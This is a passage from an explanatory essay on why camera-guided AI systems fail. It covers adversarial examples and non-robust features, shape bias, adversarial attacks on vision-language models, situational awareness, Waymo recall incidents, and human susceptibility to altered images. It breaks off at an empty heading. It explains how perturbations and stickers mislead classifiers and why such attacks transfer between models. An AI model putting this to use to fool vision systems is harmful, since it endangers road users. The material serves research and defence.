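The new network correctly classified 63.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent by guessing. On the simplified ImageNet, it scored 87.9 percent, compared with 96.6 percent after normal training.

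The new network did far better than guessing on ordinary photographs, so ordinary photographs of cats must contain faint patterns similar to those that the researchers had added to the dog, and these patterns must help to predict the label "cat". If the added patterns had been meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new network would have learned to detect those quirks, found nothing like them in ordinary photographs and done little better than guessing.

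The changes may also have slightly strengthened visible cues for the new label. A follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that such leakage could account for a small amount of the accuracy. In a harder version of the experiment, the new labels followed a fixed rule, so every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. A network that relied on visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and get almost every test photograph wrong. The new network still scored 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 percent on the simplified ImageNet, so leakage is unlikely to explain the whole result.

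The result also helps to explain why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks trained separately on similar photographs are likely to pick up some of the same faint patterns, and an attack that alters those patterns will affect both. The researchers trained five network designs on the altered photographs. The designs that learned more from them were also more vulnerable to attacks computed on the original classifier, although five designs make a small sample. However, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer, and a network trained on them did not become a good classifier. Useful faint patterns therefore can't account for every adversarial example, because some attacks exploit quirks of a single network.

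In another experiment, Ilyas's group tried to remove the faint patterns from the training data. They started with a network that had been trained on correctly labelled images altered to mislead it, a method called adversarial training. They then rebuilt the training photographs to keep mainly the cues that this network used. A new network trained on the rebuilt photographs in the ordinary way did well on both clean and attacked images. The weakness therefore depends on the cues in the training photographs as well as on the training method.

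### Spurious cues and fragile cues

People often use the word "shortcut" for both the grass behind a cow and the faint patterns in Ilyas's photographs, but the two fail for different reasons. Grass is a spurious cue because it predicts "cow" only as long as cows stay in fields, and a network that relies on it has learned something false about cows. The faint patterns predicted the correct label in ordinary photographs the network had never processed, but they are non-robust, meaning that a tiny change can reverse them. Most people can't see or make sense of these patterns, although *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) notes that people can sometimes decipher adversarial images.

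Grass is a spurious cue for cows, and photographs of cows on beaches would teach a network not to rely on it. A network can also use a faint pattern that does predict the animal in the photographs it normally receives, and it then fails when somebody changes the pattern without changing the animal. More ordinary photographs of cows would only reinforce its reliance on that pattern, so developers have to alter the images or the training goal, as they do in adversarial training.

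The line between shortcuts and generally useful patterns is less clear in practice. Ilyas's test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so a shortcut would also pass the test. The experiment can't show whether the faint patterns belong to cats in general or to the cameras and file formats behind those particular pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a related doubt about whether the patterns are useful in general, since Ilyas's group extracted them from networks trained with labels. Geirhos and colleagues attribute adversarial examples at least partly to shortcut learning.

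The experiment also involved changes too faint to survive printing. The stickers on the stop sign must have worked through cues strong enough for a phone camera to record, perhaps local shapes or contrasts that people can see but would not read as part of a speed limit sign. Ilyas's explanation could extend to such cues, but his group's results do not show that it does.

### Newer models prefer shape but remain vulnerable

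Texture no longer dominates as strongly. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that Google's ViT-22B, a vision model with 22 billion weights, reached a shape bias of 87 percent on the cue-conflict pictures. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested vision-language models that are now several generations old. These models take images and text together and answer in text. When they chose from a list of labels, most preferred shape, with scores between 52.9 and 73.8 percent. Changing only the wording of the question could move one model's score between 49 and 72 percent, so the test partly measures how a model interprets the task.

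The change also depends on training, not only on size or architecture. In Burgert's shuffling test, ResNet-50 trained with a modern procedure kept 62 percent of its accuracy, compared with 28 percent without it. CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions, kept 76 percent, the same as people. Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for shape in versions of CLIP and in DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Generative models, which learn what whole pictures look like, also lean towards shape, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). These results make sense if the preference for local detail came from a training task that could be solved using local detail alone.

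A higher shape bias has not brought a matching gain in resistance to deliberate changes. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compared networks trained in different ways and found that the most resistant were adversarially trained ones with a shape bias of about 50 percent, and that networks with a higher bias were no more resistant.

Results conflict on whether adversarial training makes networks prefer shape. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reported a strong shape bias in such networks. Kim and colleagues also found a large shift towards shape when they tested 12 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 on the original cue-conflict pictures. On their own cleaner images, they found no significant shift, and the networks had not become better at using either cue. The earlier link between resistance and shape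 may therefore have come from the test pictures.

Two studies tested more specific ideas from human vision on neural networks. People recognise objects mainly from detail within a middle range of sizes. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) found that networks pushed to rely on the same range became markedly easier to attack. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) used an attack that destroys texture but leaves part of an object's outline, and predicted that a shape-biased vision transformer would recognise these images better than a convolutional network would. Relative to its accuracy on clean images, the transformer did worse, by 8 to 11 percentage points.

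The mislabelled photographs make these results less surprising. The cue-conflict test shows whether a network follows shape or visible texture when the two conflict. It does not test whether the network also uses faint patterns, which an attacker can change without altering either.

Direct attacks on newer models support this explanation. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that computed changes to the image lowered the accuracy of both vision-language models tested. Llama 3.2 Vision, one of the two, lost about 10 percentage points, and stronger changes lowered its accuracy little further. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image classifiers with cruder alterations, such as coloured masks and inserted objects, that were not computed from the model's weights. The most resistant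 was a large version of DINOv2, one of the models that rely more on shape, but the alterations still made it misclassify 10.3 percent of the images on average.

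## What situational understanding means and how it can be tested

Most of the experiments described so far record which label a network gives a picture, but the claim that machines fail because they lack situational understanding is about what they do with the labels. To test that claim, we need a definition of situational understanding that a machine could clearly meet or fail to meet.

### Endsley's three levels

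The standard definition comes from research on people who operate aircraft and other complex machines. According to IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, Mica Endsley set it out in a 1995 paper. She divided situational awareness into perceiving the things in a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what is likely to happen to them next. Comprehension depends on the person's goals, so the same patch of ice means more to a driver about to brake than to a passenger.

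Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph on a straight road, and an insurance company has put up a roadside advertisement with a life-size photograph of a stop sign.

1. **Perception.** The car's sensors pick up a red octagon with the word "STOP", a large flat board around it, a road with no junction or stop line, and a truck 20 metres behind.
2. **Comprehension.** The octagon is part of an advertisement, so it gives no instruction to traffic. The truck makes sudden braking dangerous.
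3. **Projection.** Other drivers will pass the board without slowing. If the car brakes hard, the truck's driver has little time to react, because at 40 mph a truck covers 20 metres in just over a second.

A car that detects the octagon but doesn't recognise it as part of an advertisement may brake in front of the truck, while a car that misses the octagon correctly drives on. In this scene, better perception without comprehension leads to a worse result, and a correct movement doesn't prove that the car understood anything.

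Endsley also kept awareness separate from decisions. A pilot can understand a situation perfectly and still make a bad choice. Similarly, a car's planner might receive an accurate account of the scene but weigh the risks badly, so a wrong movement doesn't prove a lack of understanding either.

### Recognition, confidence, common sense and prediction

Situational understanding is easy to confuse with recognition and calibrated confidence. Recognition supplies the labels, and a system can label everything in the advertisement scene correctly without working out that the stop sign applies to nobody. Calibrated confidence reflects how often such labels are correct. A detector could have well-calibrated confidence of 97 percent that the board shows a stop sign, but that would not help it decide whether to stop.

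Common sense is general knowledge about how the world usually works, for example, that advertisements contain pictures of things that aren't there. Situational understanding applies that knowledge to a particular scene. A driving model might correctly answer a written question about stop signs in advertisements but still brake for a stop sign pictured on a billboard if its planner doesn't use that knowledge.

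A predictive model of the world estimates what will happen next, so it comes closest to Endsley's third level. It can also score how unexpected an event was by applying the logarithmic training-loss formula to the probability it had given that event. But a driver also needs to know whether an event matters, and the score doesn't measure that. A plastic bag blowing across the road in an odd direction might score as high as a child running out. A model can also predict well by using simple patterns. Most cars on a motorway will keep about the same speed over the next second, and a program can use that fact without any information about why people drive.

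### Tests that a machine can fail

Endsley tested people by freezing a flight simulator without warning, blanking the screens and asking what was happening and what would happen next. Engineers can run a similar test on a driving system that produces an internal map or a list of objects. Testers can put the questions directly to models that answer in text, as several benchmarks now do. For a monolithic network that outputs only a path, testers have to change the scene and watch how the car moves.

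| What the test looks for | Scene | Evidence of understanding | Simpler explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | A bus stops and opens its doors | The car slows before anyone steps into the road | A rule to slow near every bus |
| Noticing what doesn't fit | A cardboard box moves along the pavement | The system treats the box as a possible person | An alarm for any unusual image |
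| Use of purpose and cause | A police car with flashing lights weaves across every lane | The car stays behind it | A rule never to pass a police car |
| Response to a change of meaning | The same stop sign appears on a post and in an advertisement | The car stops only for the one on the post | A stored map of real stop signs |

The last column matters because a system that uses a shortcut can pass a behavioural test as well as a test of labels. Testers can rule out a shortcut by adding a scene in which it gives the wrong answer. For example, drivers should normally pass a police car with care if it is parked on the hard shoulder with its lights on, so a car that always stays behind police cars would fail. Similarly, a car that relies on a stored map to know where to stop would miss a temporary stop sign put up that morning.

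Scoring scenes in pairs also helps. Suppose testers show a car equal numbers of real and advertised stop signs. A car that stops at all of them is right half the time, and so is a car that never stops. If a system ignores the difference and stops at each sign with probability *p*, its chance of getting both signs in a pair right is

*p* × (1 − *p*)

This is never more than 0.25, and it is zero for a system that always does the same thing. So a system that gets well over a quarter of the pairs right must be responding to some difference between the two scenes. Testers would still have to vary the boards, roads and weather to find out whether that difference is the relevant one.

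### A cone on the bonnet and Marines in a box

In 2023, activists in San Francisco found they could stop an empty driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stayed still until somebody removed the cone. A cone on the road usually marks a hazard or a closed lane, but a cone that travels with the car carries no information about the road ahead.

Something in the car evidently registered the cone, and the car may have stopped because it misunderstood what the cone meant. But stopping was also a reasonable response. A human driver would stop too, then get out and remove the cone, which an empty car can't do. Its designers may have decided that it should halt whenever an object is resting on it or blocking a sensor. Putting a plain box of the same size on the bonnet would help distinguish these explanations. If the car stopped for the box too, it was probably not mistaking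 the cone for a sign of a closed road.

Paul Scharre describes a military example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several days training a robot to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

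The somersaulting Marines were in full view, so the failure was one of recognition, like the classifier's trouble with buses in odd poses. The Marines under the box had hidden nearly everything that makes a person recognisable, and "box" would have been a correct label. A human guard would still have been suspicious, because boxes don't cross open ground unless something is moving them. In that case the robot lacked comprehension, or at least a response to a box moving in a way boxes normally don't. The story is second-hand and involves only eight people, so it shows that both failures are possible but not how common they are.

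### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo's recalls provide better evidence because the company has to describe each defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 robotaxis that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to "failing to recognize the construction zone" and/or "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

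The recall followed two groups of incidents. In one group, in April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo reports that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. This suggests a failure of recognition, but the phrase could also describe a car that detected a sign and didn't treat the ramp as closed.

On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones that closed them. A car that steers between cones has probably detected them as objects. A person sees a row of cones as a barrier even though a car would fit through the gaps, and Endsley's second level covers this kind of meaning, which the objects have as a group. Waymo's "and/or" doesn't specify how many of the seven cars failed to identify the zone and how many identified it but gave more weight to another hazard. In the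 second case, the planner's priorities could be at fault even if the perception system interpreted the scene correctly.

A passenger's account suggests how much evidence was available to one Waymo car in May. Elliot Slade told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

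To address both causes, Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detect that they might be in one. Slowing down is useful even when a car does not fully understand a closure. Waymo finished installing the software on June 29.

Similar incidents happened again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo had updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing that Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. The three cars on November 9 still entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped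 freeway trips nationwide. On November 19 it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, and it was still working on a remedy at the end of the month.

### A police road block and a hidden officer

California's regulator also cited a car that tried to pass a rolling road block, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. In a rolling road block, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake, often to make a gap in the traffic while someone clears debris. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, recalls not knowing what was happening when he first encountered one. He still slowed down and stayed behind, because an officer who swerves with flashing lights probably doesn't want to be overtaken. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before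 the police blocked its way.

The Waymo almost certainly detected a vehicle, since it went round the police car. It may not have registered the flashing lights, but any vehicle weaving across every lane is a good reason to hang back. The Waymo therefore failed to understand the scene, whether or not it also failed to recognise the lights. Waymo's June remedy had included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. If this car did not detect one, the improvement would not have applied.

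Waymo filed a second recall on November 19, covering intersections where a person directs the traffic, after a collision on May 8. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer signalled, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car followed the officer's directions before its view was blocked. A crash report from Austin, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, probably concerns the same event. It gives the car's speed as 8 mph and lists property damage but no injuries.

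This collision is the closest thing in the filings to a test in which a scene's meaning changes but its appearance does not. The car had recognised the officer's signal, since it stopped. Once the officer was out of sight, the intersection may have looked much like any clear intersection, but the officer's instruction from a few seconds earlier was still in force.

Memory alone might have prevented the collision, just as the tracker in the simulated car kept a record of a stop sign after the detector lost it. But engineers would have to decide how long the car should follow an instruction. If it waits only ten seconds, it will move too early when an officer stops traffic for a minute, but if it waits until the officer waves it on, it could wait forever after the officer has gone home. A person handles both cases by considering why the officer stopped traffic and whether that reason still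 applies.

Waymo's cars have made a similar error with school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights could drive on while the lights were still flashing. In the incident that led NHTSA to investigate, a car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and passed the extended stop arm on the other side. The stop suggests that the perception system had detected the bus and probably its signals. The car then drove on even though the signals were meant to protect the children until they had crossed.

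NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. The system detected the danger but responded too weakly. It may have lacked an adequate estimate of what deep water does to a car, which would be a failure of projection, or its planner may have had such an estimate and allowed too much risk. The filing's description of the defect fits either explanation.

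### Waymo's overall safety record

These failures come from a fleet with a strong safety record. Waymo (2026) compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas over more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. Its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, and 82 percent fewer that caused any reported injury. The comparison includes all crashes, regardless of fault.

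Earlier studies support the same conclusion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 paper on crashes involving automated driving systems, summarises an analysis of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, which found 80 percent fewer crashes per mile with a reported injury and 55 percent fewer reported to police. A later analysis of 56.7 million miles found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Drivers at intersections have to anticipate what others will do, so this is some evidence that the cars handle Endsley's third level well in ordinary traffic. Part of the advantage may also come from better perception, since the cars have sensors facing every direction and are never drunk or distracted.

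The record covers only part of what the recalls concern. Waymo compares its cars with human crash rates on surface streets, while the construction-zone incidents happened on freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. And crash statistics don't include a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven closed-lane incidents in the November recall, so they would not change its crash rate.

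A car can therefore have a low crash rate and still understand unusual scenes poorly. Most miles involve familiar situations, and in unfamiliar ones the car can often prevent a crash by avoiding obstacles, or the police can prevent one by responding quickly. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, and the filings don't show how often they do so per mile. The incidents are evidence of how the cars fail, but they don't show that the cars fail more often than people.

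### Is understanding anything more than getting cases right?

A sceptic could object that "understanding" adds nothing to this account. Every test above checks the ability to tell situations apart: a real sign from a printed one, a still box from a moving one, a clear intersection from one where an officer has stopped the traffic. If a car made all these distinctions as reliably as a good driver, no test would show that anything was missing. Saying that a car failed because it lacked understanding would then only repeat that it got the case wrong. It would be as circular as the claim by the doctor in Molière's play that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

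The usual reply is that two systems can give the same answers in different ways. The philosopher Ned Block made this point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up each reply in an enormous table. The machine would pass any conversation test of limited length, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because people had worked out all the answers beforehand.

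Nobody could build such a table for driving. Suppose the right action depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether an officer is present or a lane has cones across it. There are 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion, and checking them all at one per second would take 34 years. Many combinations would never occur or would call for the same action, but real scenes also involve far more than 30 facts. A car that acts correctly in combinations it has never encountered must therefore have a general method for applying what it has learned about the parts to new arrangements of them. "Understanding" is a reasonable name for that method if it takes account of purposes, causes and likely consequences.

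Unlike a list of past errors, this version of the idea lets us predict how correcting one of a system's responses will affect the others. If the system handles closures by a general method, correcting its response to one kind of closure should also improve its response to other kinds. If it relies on many separate distinctions, each correction should help mainly with similar cases. The network that learned odd poses of some buses but still failed on other buses is an example of the second pattern.

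Waymo's history looks more like the second pattern, but it is weak evidence. Cars entered closed lanes again after the June remedy and after the November 6 update. The Straits Times reports that most of the school-bus violations under investigation also came after Waymo said it had installed a remedy. But these were repeats of the same kind of failure, so the remedies may have been inadequate even for the cases they targeted. The fleet also grew, which gave its cars more opportunities to fail.

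Hogan's view is closer to the sceptic's. He expects engineers to solve such situations one at a time, "just as you and I eventually figured these things out". People do learn to drive partly from individual cases, but a driver who meets a rolling road block for the first time already has years of experience with police, traffic and other people's intentions. Yet Hogan's own first road block illustrates what understanding adds. He had no rule for the situation and didn't know what the police were doing, but he knew enough about why officers use flashing lights to stay behind.

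Understanding means more than a high score on familiar cases, because it implies that a system will also do well in cases nobody prepared it for. The sceptic is right that it need not be something no test could detect. Recall filings can't measure it, though, because they list the closures that cars drove into and leave out the unfamiliar ones that cars handled correctly.

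## Whether missing understanding is what makes these systems fail

Recalls and attack experiments show that camera-guided machines fail, but they leave open whether missing understanding is the reason. The common explanation is easier to test if we write it as an argument in steps:

1. The system labels what it sees without a model of the situation.
2. Its labels rest on cues that can change while the situation stays the same.
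3. Nothing else in the system uses the situation to reject a wrong label.
4. So a small change can drive the whole system into failure.

Steps 2 and 3 are enough to explain how the car can fail. If a sticker can change a label that affects the car's movement, and nothing rejects the wrong label, the sticker can make the car fail, whatever else the system lacks. The missing model in step 1 is supposed to explain why the labels are fragile and why nothing catches the errors. But if a system with a better grasp of the scene would be just as easy to mislead, missing understanding is not the cause of these failures, even though it accompanies them.

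### Does the system have a model of the situation?

The classifier in the stop-sign experiment received only cropped pictures of the sign and had no such model. But a self-driving car that tracks a cyclist, predicts where she will be in three seconds and plans a path around her does have a model of its situation, in the ordinary sense. Waymo's low crash rate would be hard to explain if its cars had no such model.

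A model can be accurate about positions and speeds, though, and still leave out what things mean. The Waymo car that moved into the intersection may have had a good estimate of where every visible object was, but it did not act on an officer's instruction that still applied. For a whole car, step 1 should therefore be narrowed to the claim that the system lacks a model of the parts of the situation that would show the label is wrong. Researchers would have to establish this separately for each system and each kind of scene.

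### Why errors can lie close to almost every image

The evidence for step 2 is that networks rely heavily on small local details and on faint patterns that people can't see. This suggests that a network with a better idea of what a stop sign is would be harder to fool. The geometric explanation casts doubt on that. According to this explanation, images have so many dimensions that even a classifier that rarely makes mistakes can have an error close to almost every input.

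*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task with no textures, shapes or meanings to misunderstand. A network had to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres had the same centre in a space of 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors and found some on the spheres themselves. The nearest error they found to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

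The reason is that almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever direction we call north. Suppose a classifier gets 1 percent of the inner sphere wrong, and all of its errors are in a cap around the north pole. This arrangement keeps the errors as far as possible from the other points. But there is so little surface near the pole that the cap has to extend almost to the equator to cover 1 percent, so a typical point is still close to its edge. The researchers proved that, for any classifier,

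average distance to the nearest error ≤ about z ÷ √n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and z is the number of standard deviations above the average beyond which the share of a bell curve equals the error rate. For an error rate of 1 percent, z is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the limit is about 0.10. For an error rate of one in 10 million, z is 5.2 and the limit is about 0.23. So making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the limit. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a related result, that nearly every point in a large enough class lies near the edge of that class.

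In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied similar reasoning to photographs, which don't lie on spheres, by adding random noise. If the noise typically changes each of an image's 3,072 numbers by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the noisy image is about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, from the original. Most of that movement is in directions that don't affect the label. The noise typically moves the image by only 0.1 in the direction that leads straight to the wrong label. If a linear classifier gets 1 percent of the noisy images wrong, the nearest error must be 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, from the original. An attacker can move the image directly to that error, which is more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy image is.

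Ford and colleagues found that real image classifiers roughly matched this prediction. On this account, adversarial examples need no special explanation, because a classifier that sometimes fails in heavy noise should have errors about this close to the original image.

### What the geometry leaves unexplained

The results for real images are less rigorous than those for spheres. Ford and colleagues' proof covers images that already contain noise, and for clean images they rely on the observed match with a linear classifier. Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that human perception doesn't follow a simple measure of distance.

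Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 percent of handwritten digits but was 6.59 away from a digit on average. A real network's errors were only 1.3 away on average, even though its error rate was slightly lower. Errors could geometrically have been about five times as far away, so something about the network or its training must have brought them closer.

The training data may partly explain these failures. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that many directions lead away from it. A network can label natural images well and still mislabel the images just beside them. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested this on an artificial visual task. Ordinary errors were mostly on borderline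 images that people would also find difficult, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Adversarial errors fell by 90 percent when the altered images were limited to ones the task itself could have produced.

The geometric explanation also doesn't explain stickers well. In an image of 3,072 numbers, a sticker that covers 5 percent of them and changes each by 0.5 moves the image by √154 × 0.5, or about 6.2. That is further than the typical noisy image in the example above, and about 27 times as far as the nearest error. The geometry explains why faint noise can work, but a sticker attack doesn't need an error so close by because it relies on a visible pattern that outweighs the rest of the sign.

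Geometry doesn't rule out missing understanding either. It explains why most inputs are close to an error if there are any errors, but not why there are errors. On the sphere task, Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision rule they could read exactly. A perfect rule needed 500 numbers to fall within a certain range. After training on a million points, most of the numbers were outside that range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points because the wrong numbers nearly always balanced out. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect rule and had no adversarial examples. The researchers describe the flawed version as very accurate while "misunderstanding" the task. A defender of step 2 could say that a sign reader also misunderstands its task, and that geometry makes the misunderstanding easy to exploit.

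### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Even a network with random weights can have this weakness, according to *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025). Such a network has learned no cues, so the weakness doesn't require bad ones, though they may still make it worse in trained networks.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that networks are vulnerable to attack because of how they store information. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. Because of this overlap, activating one feature slightly activates others. This rarely matters, because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly so that the side effects add up. In small artificial networks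 that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, more overlap generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. Adversarial training also seemed to reduce overlap in ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, judging by an indirect measure. Gorton and Lewis could not test whether overlap causes the weakness in real networks, because nobody has a way to change it directly there.

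If this is right, understanding might not help much. A network that represented officers' instructions and closed lanes as well as signs would have more features to store, and an attacker could exploit any overlap between those features too.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how widely images can vary while a network confidently gives them the same label. They started with random noise and adjusted it until the network was more than 90 percent confident that it was, for example, a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For a standard network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of one category varied in only 10 to 20. If the images a network calls cats vary in almost every direction,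 nearly every image is close to one of them.

Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had categories with fewer dimensions. Even in the most resistant networks, categories had about 250 dimensions, and only a few of the smallest categories produced images that people could recognise. This explanation involves both geometry and something like misunderstanding, since the network's "cat" category includes static that no person would call a cat. But the method may partly measure the weakness it is meant to explain. Each search began with noise and stopped as soon as the network was confident. If a small adjustment was enough, the final images would still vary along almost as many dimensions as the noise did.

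### People misread altered images too

These alterations can also mislead people who see a photograph only briefly, which suggests that understanding does not always prevent misreadings. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people altered photographs for about 65 milliseconds, followed by flashes of a masking pattern, and had them choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The researchers had computed the alterations to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each that imitated the blur of the human eye. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on altered photographs than on clean ones. As a control, the researchers turned the same alteration upside down before adding it, and 22 of the 35 did worse with the original alteration than with the flipped one.

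In another condition, people had to choose between two incorrect labels. For example, they might see an airplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the intended label more than half the time, so the alterations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

However, the effect on people was small. In another experiment of the same design, also with 38 people, the alterations raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*). In Elsayed's experiment, the attacks succeeded 57 to 89 percent of the time on networks that the researchers had not used to compute them.

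Veerabadran's group also ran three experiments without a time limit, each with about 390 people. Participants saw two almost identical versions of one photograph and chose, for example, the more cat-like one, even if the photograph showed something else. If the alterations had no effect, people's choices would match the networks' output half the time. They matched it about 4 percentage points more often in one experiment and about 6 points more often in the other two. This shows that people are sensitive to the same faint patterns as the networks. It doesn't show that they misread the photographs, because the alterations were the only difference they could use to choose.

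Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people could guess a network's wrong answers. Across eight experiments with 1,800 people, they used images that had fooled networks, including meaningless patterns and some of the altered 3D objects from Athalye's group. In the first experiment, people saw a pattern with two labels, one from the network and one picked at random, and chose the network's label 74 percent of the time. When people chose from 48 labels, the network's label was among the five most popular answers for 63 percent of the images, compared with about 10 percent by chance.

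*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined these results and found that the agreement was weak and came largely from educated guesses based on features such as colour. In experiments that controlled the choice of images and labels, agreement fell to nearly chance level. People can therefore sometimes see why a network gave a strange answer, but this is poor evidence that they would make the same mistake.

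Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) report the largest effects on people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used adversarially trained networks to compute alterations to images, then showed people the altered images for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose from nine animal categories. With the largest alterations in the main tests, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent by chance. Alterations of the same size computed on ordinary networks had almost no effect. Showing the images for longer, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

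Gaziv's participants may not have made a mistake. If a slightly altered picture of a dog now looks like a bird to most people, perhaps it has become a picture of a bird. Elsayed's images are clearer cases of adversarial examples, because people who could take their time generally still saw the original object.

None of these experiments involved a road or a task in which the surroundings mattered. They do show that human vision relies partly on cues that small changes can disrupt. The participants presumably understood the world as well as anyone, so understanding can't be enough to protect a quick first impression from such changes.

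### What a failure reveals about ability

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, warns against inferring from a strange error that a machine lacks an ability. What a system does on a given occasion (its performance) may not show everything it knows (its competence). Infants stare longer at an object that seems to float without support, so they have some grasp of gravity, but they still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands. In other cases the ability really is missing. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, in case his vocal tract was the only obstacle to language, and he still never mastered the grammar.

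Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, as Elsayed's group did with the blur layer, and giving people machine limits, such as a fixed list of labels. Sometimes it is fairer to give people and machines different versions of the task. A gap can remain after such adjustments. People easily judge whether two shapes are the same, for example, but nine convolutional networks did little or no better than chance. Explaining such gaps also requires caution. Earlier work had suggested that a network needed internal feedback for a visual reasoning task, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that it might not.

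The stop-sign experiment was not a fair comparison in Firestone's sense. The classifier had to choose one of 17 labels for a cropped picture, while a driver would also see the junction and could answer "a stop sign with stickers on it". A fairer test would show people the same crops for a fraction of a second and give them the same 17 labels. They would probably still choose "stop". That would mean they could read the sign without any information about the situation, so the classifier's error would be better evidence of poor recognition than of poor understanding of the situation.

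The distinction affects how engineers should fix the system, even though only performance matters to anyone in the car's path. If the network's internal calculations already distinguish a stickered stop sign from a speed limit sign, engineers may only need to change how the rest of the system uses those calculations. Otherwise, the network needs different training or a different design.

### Does anything reject the wrong label?

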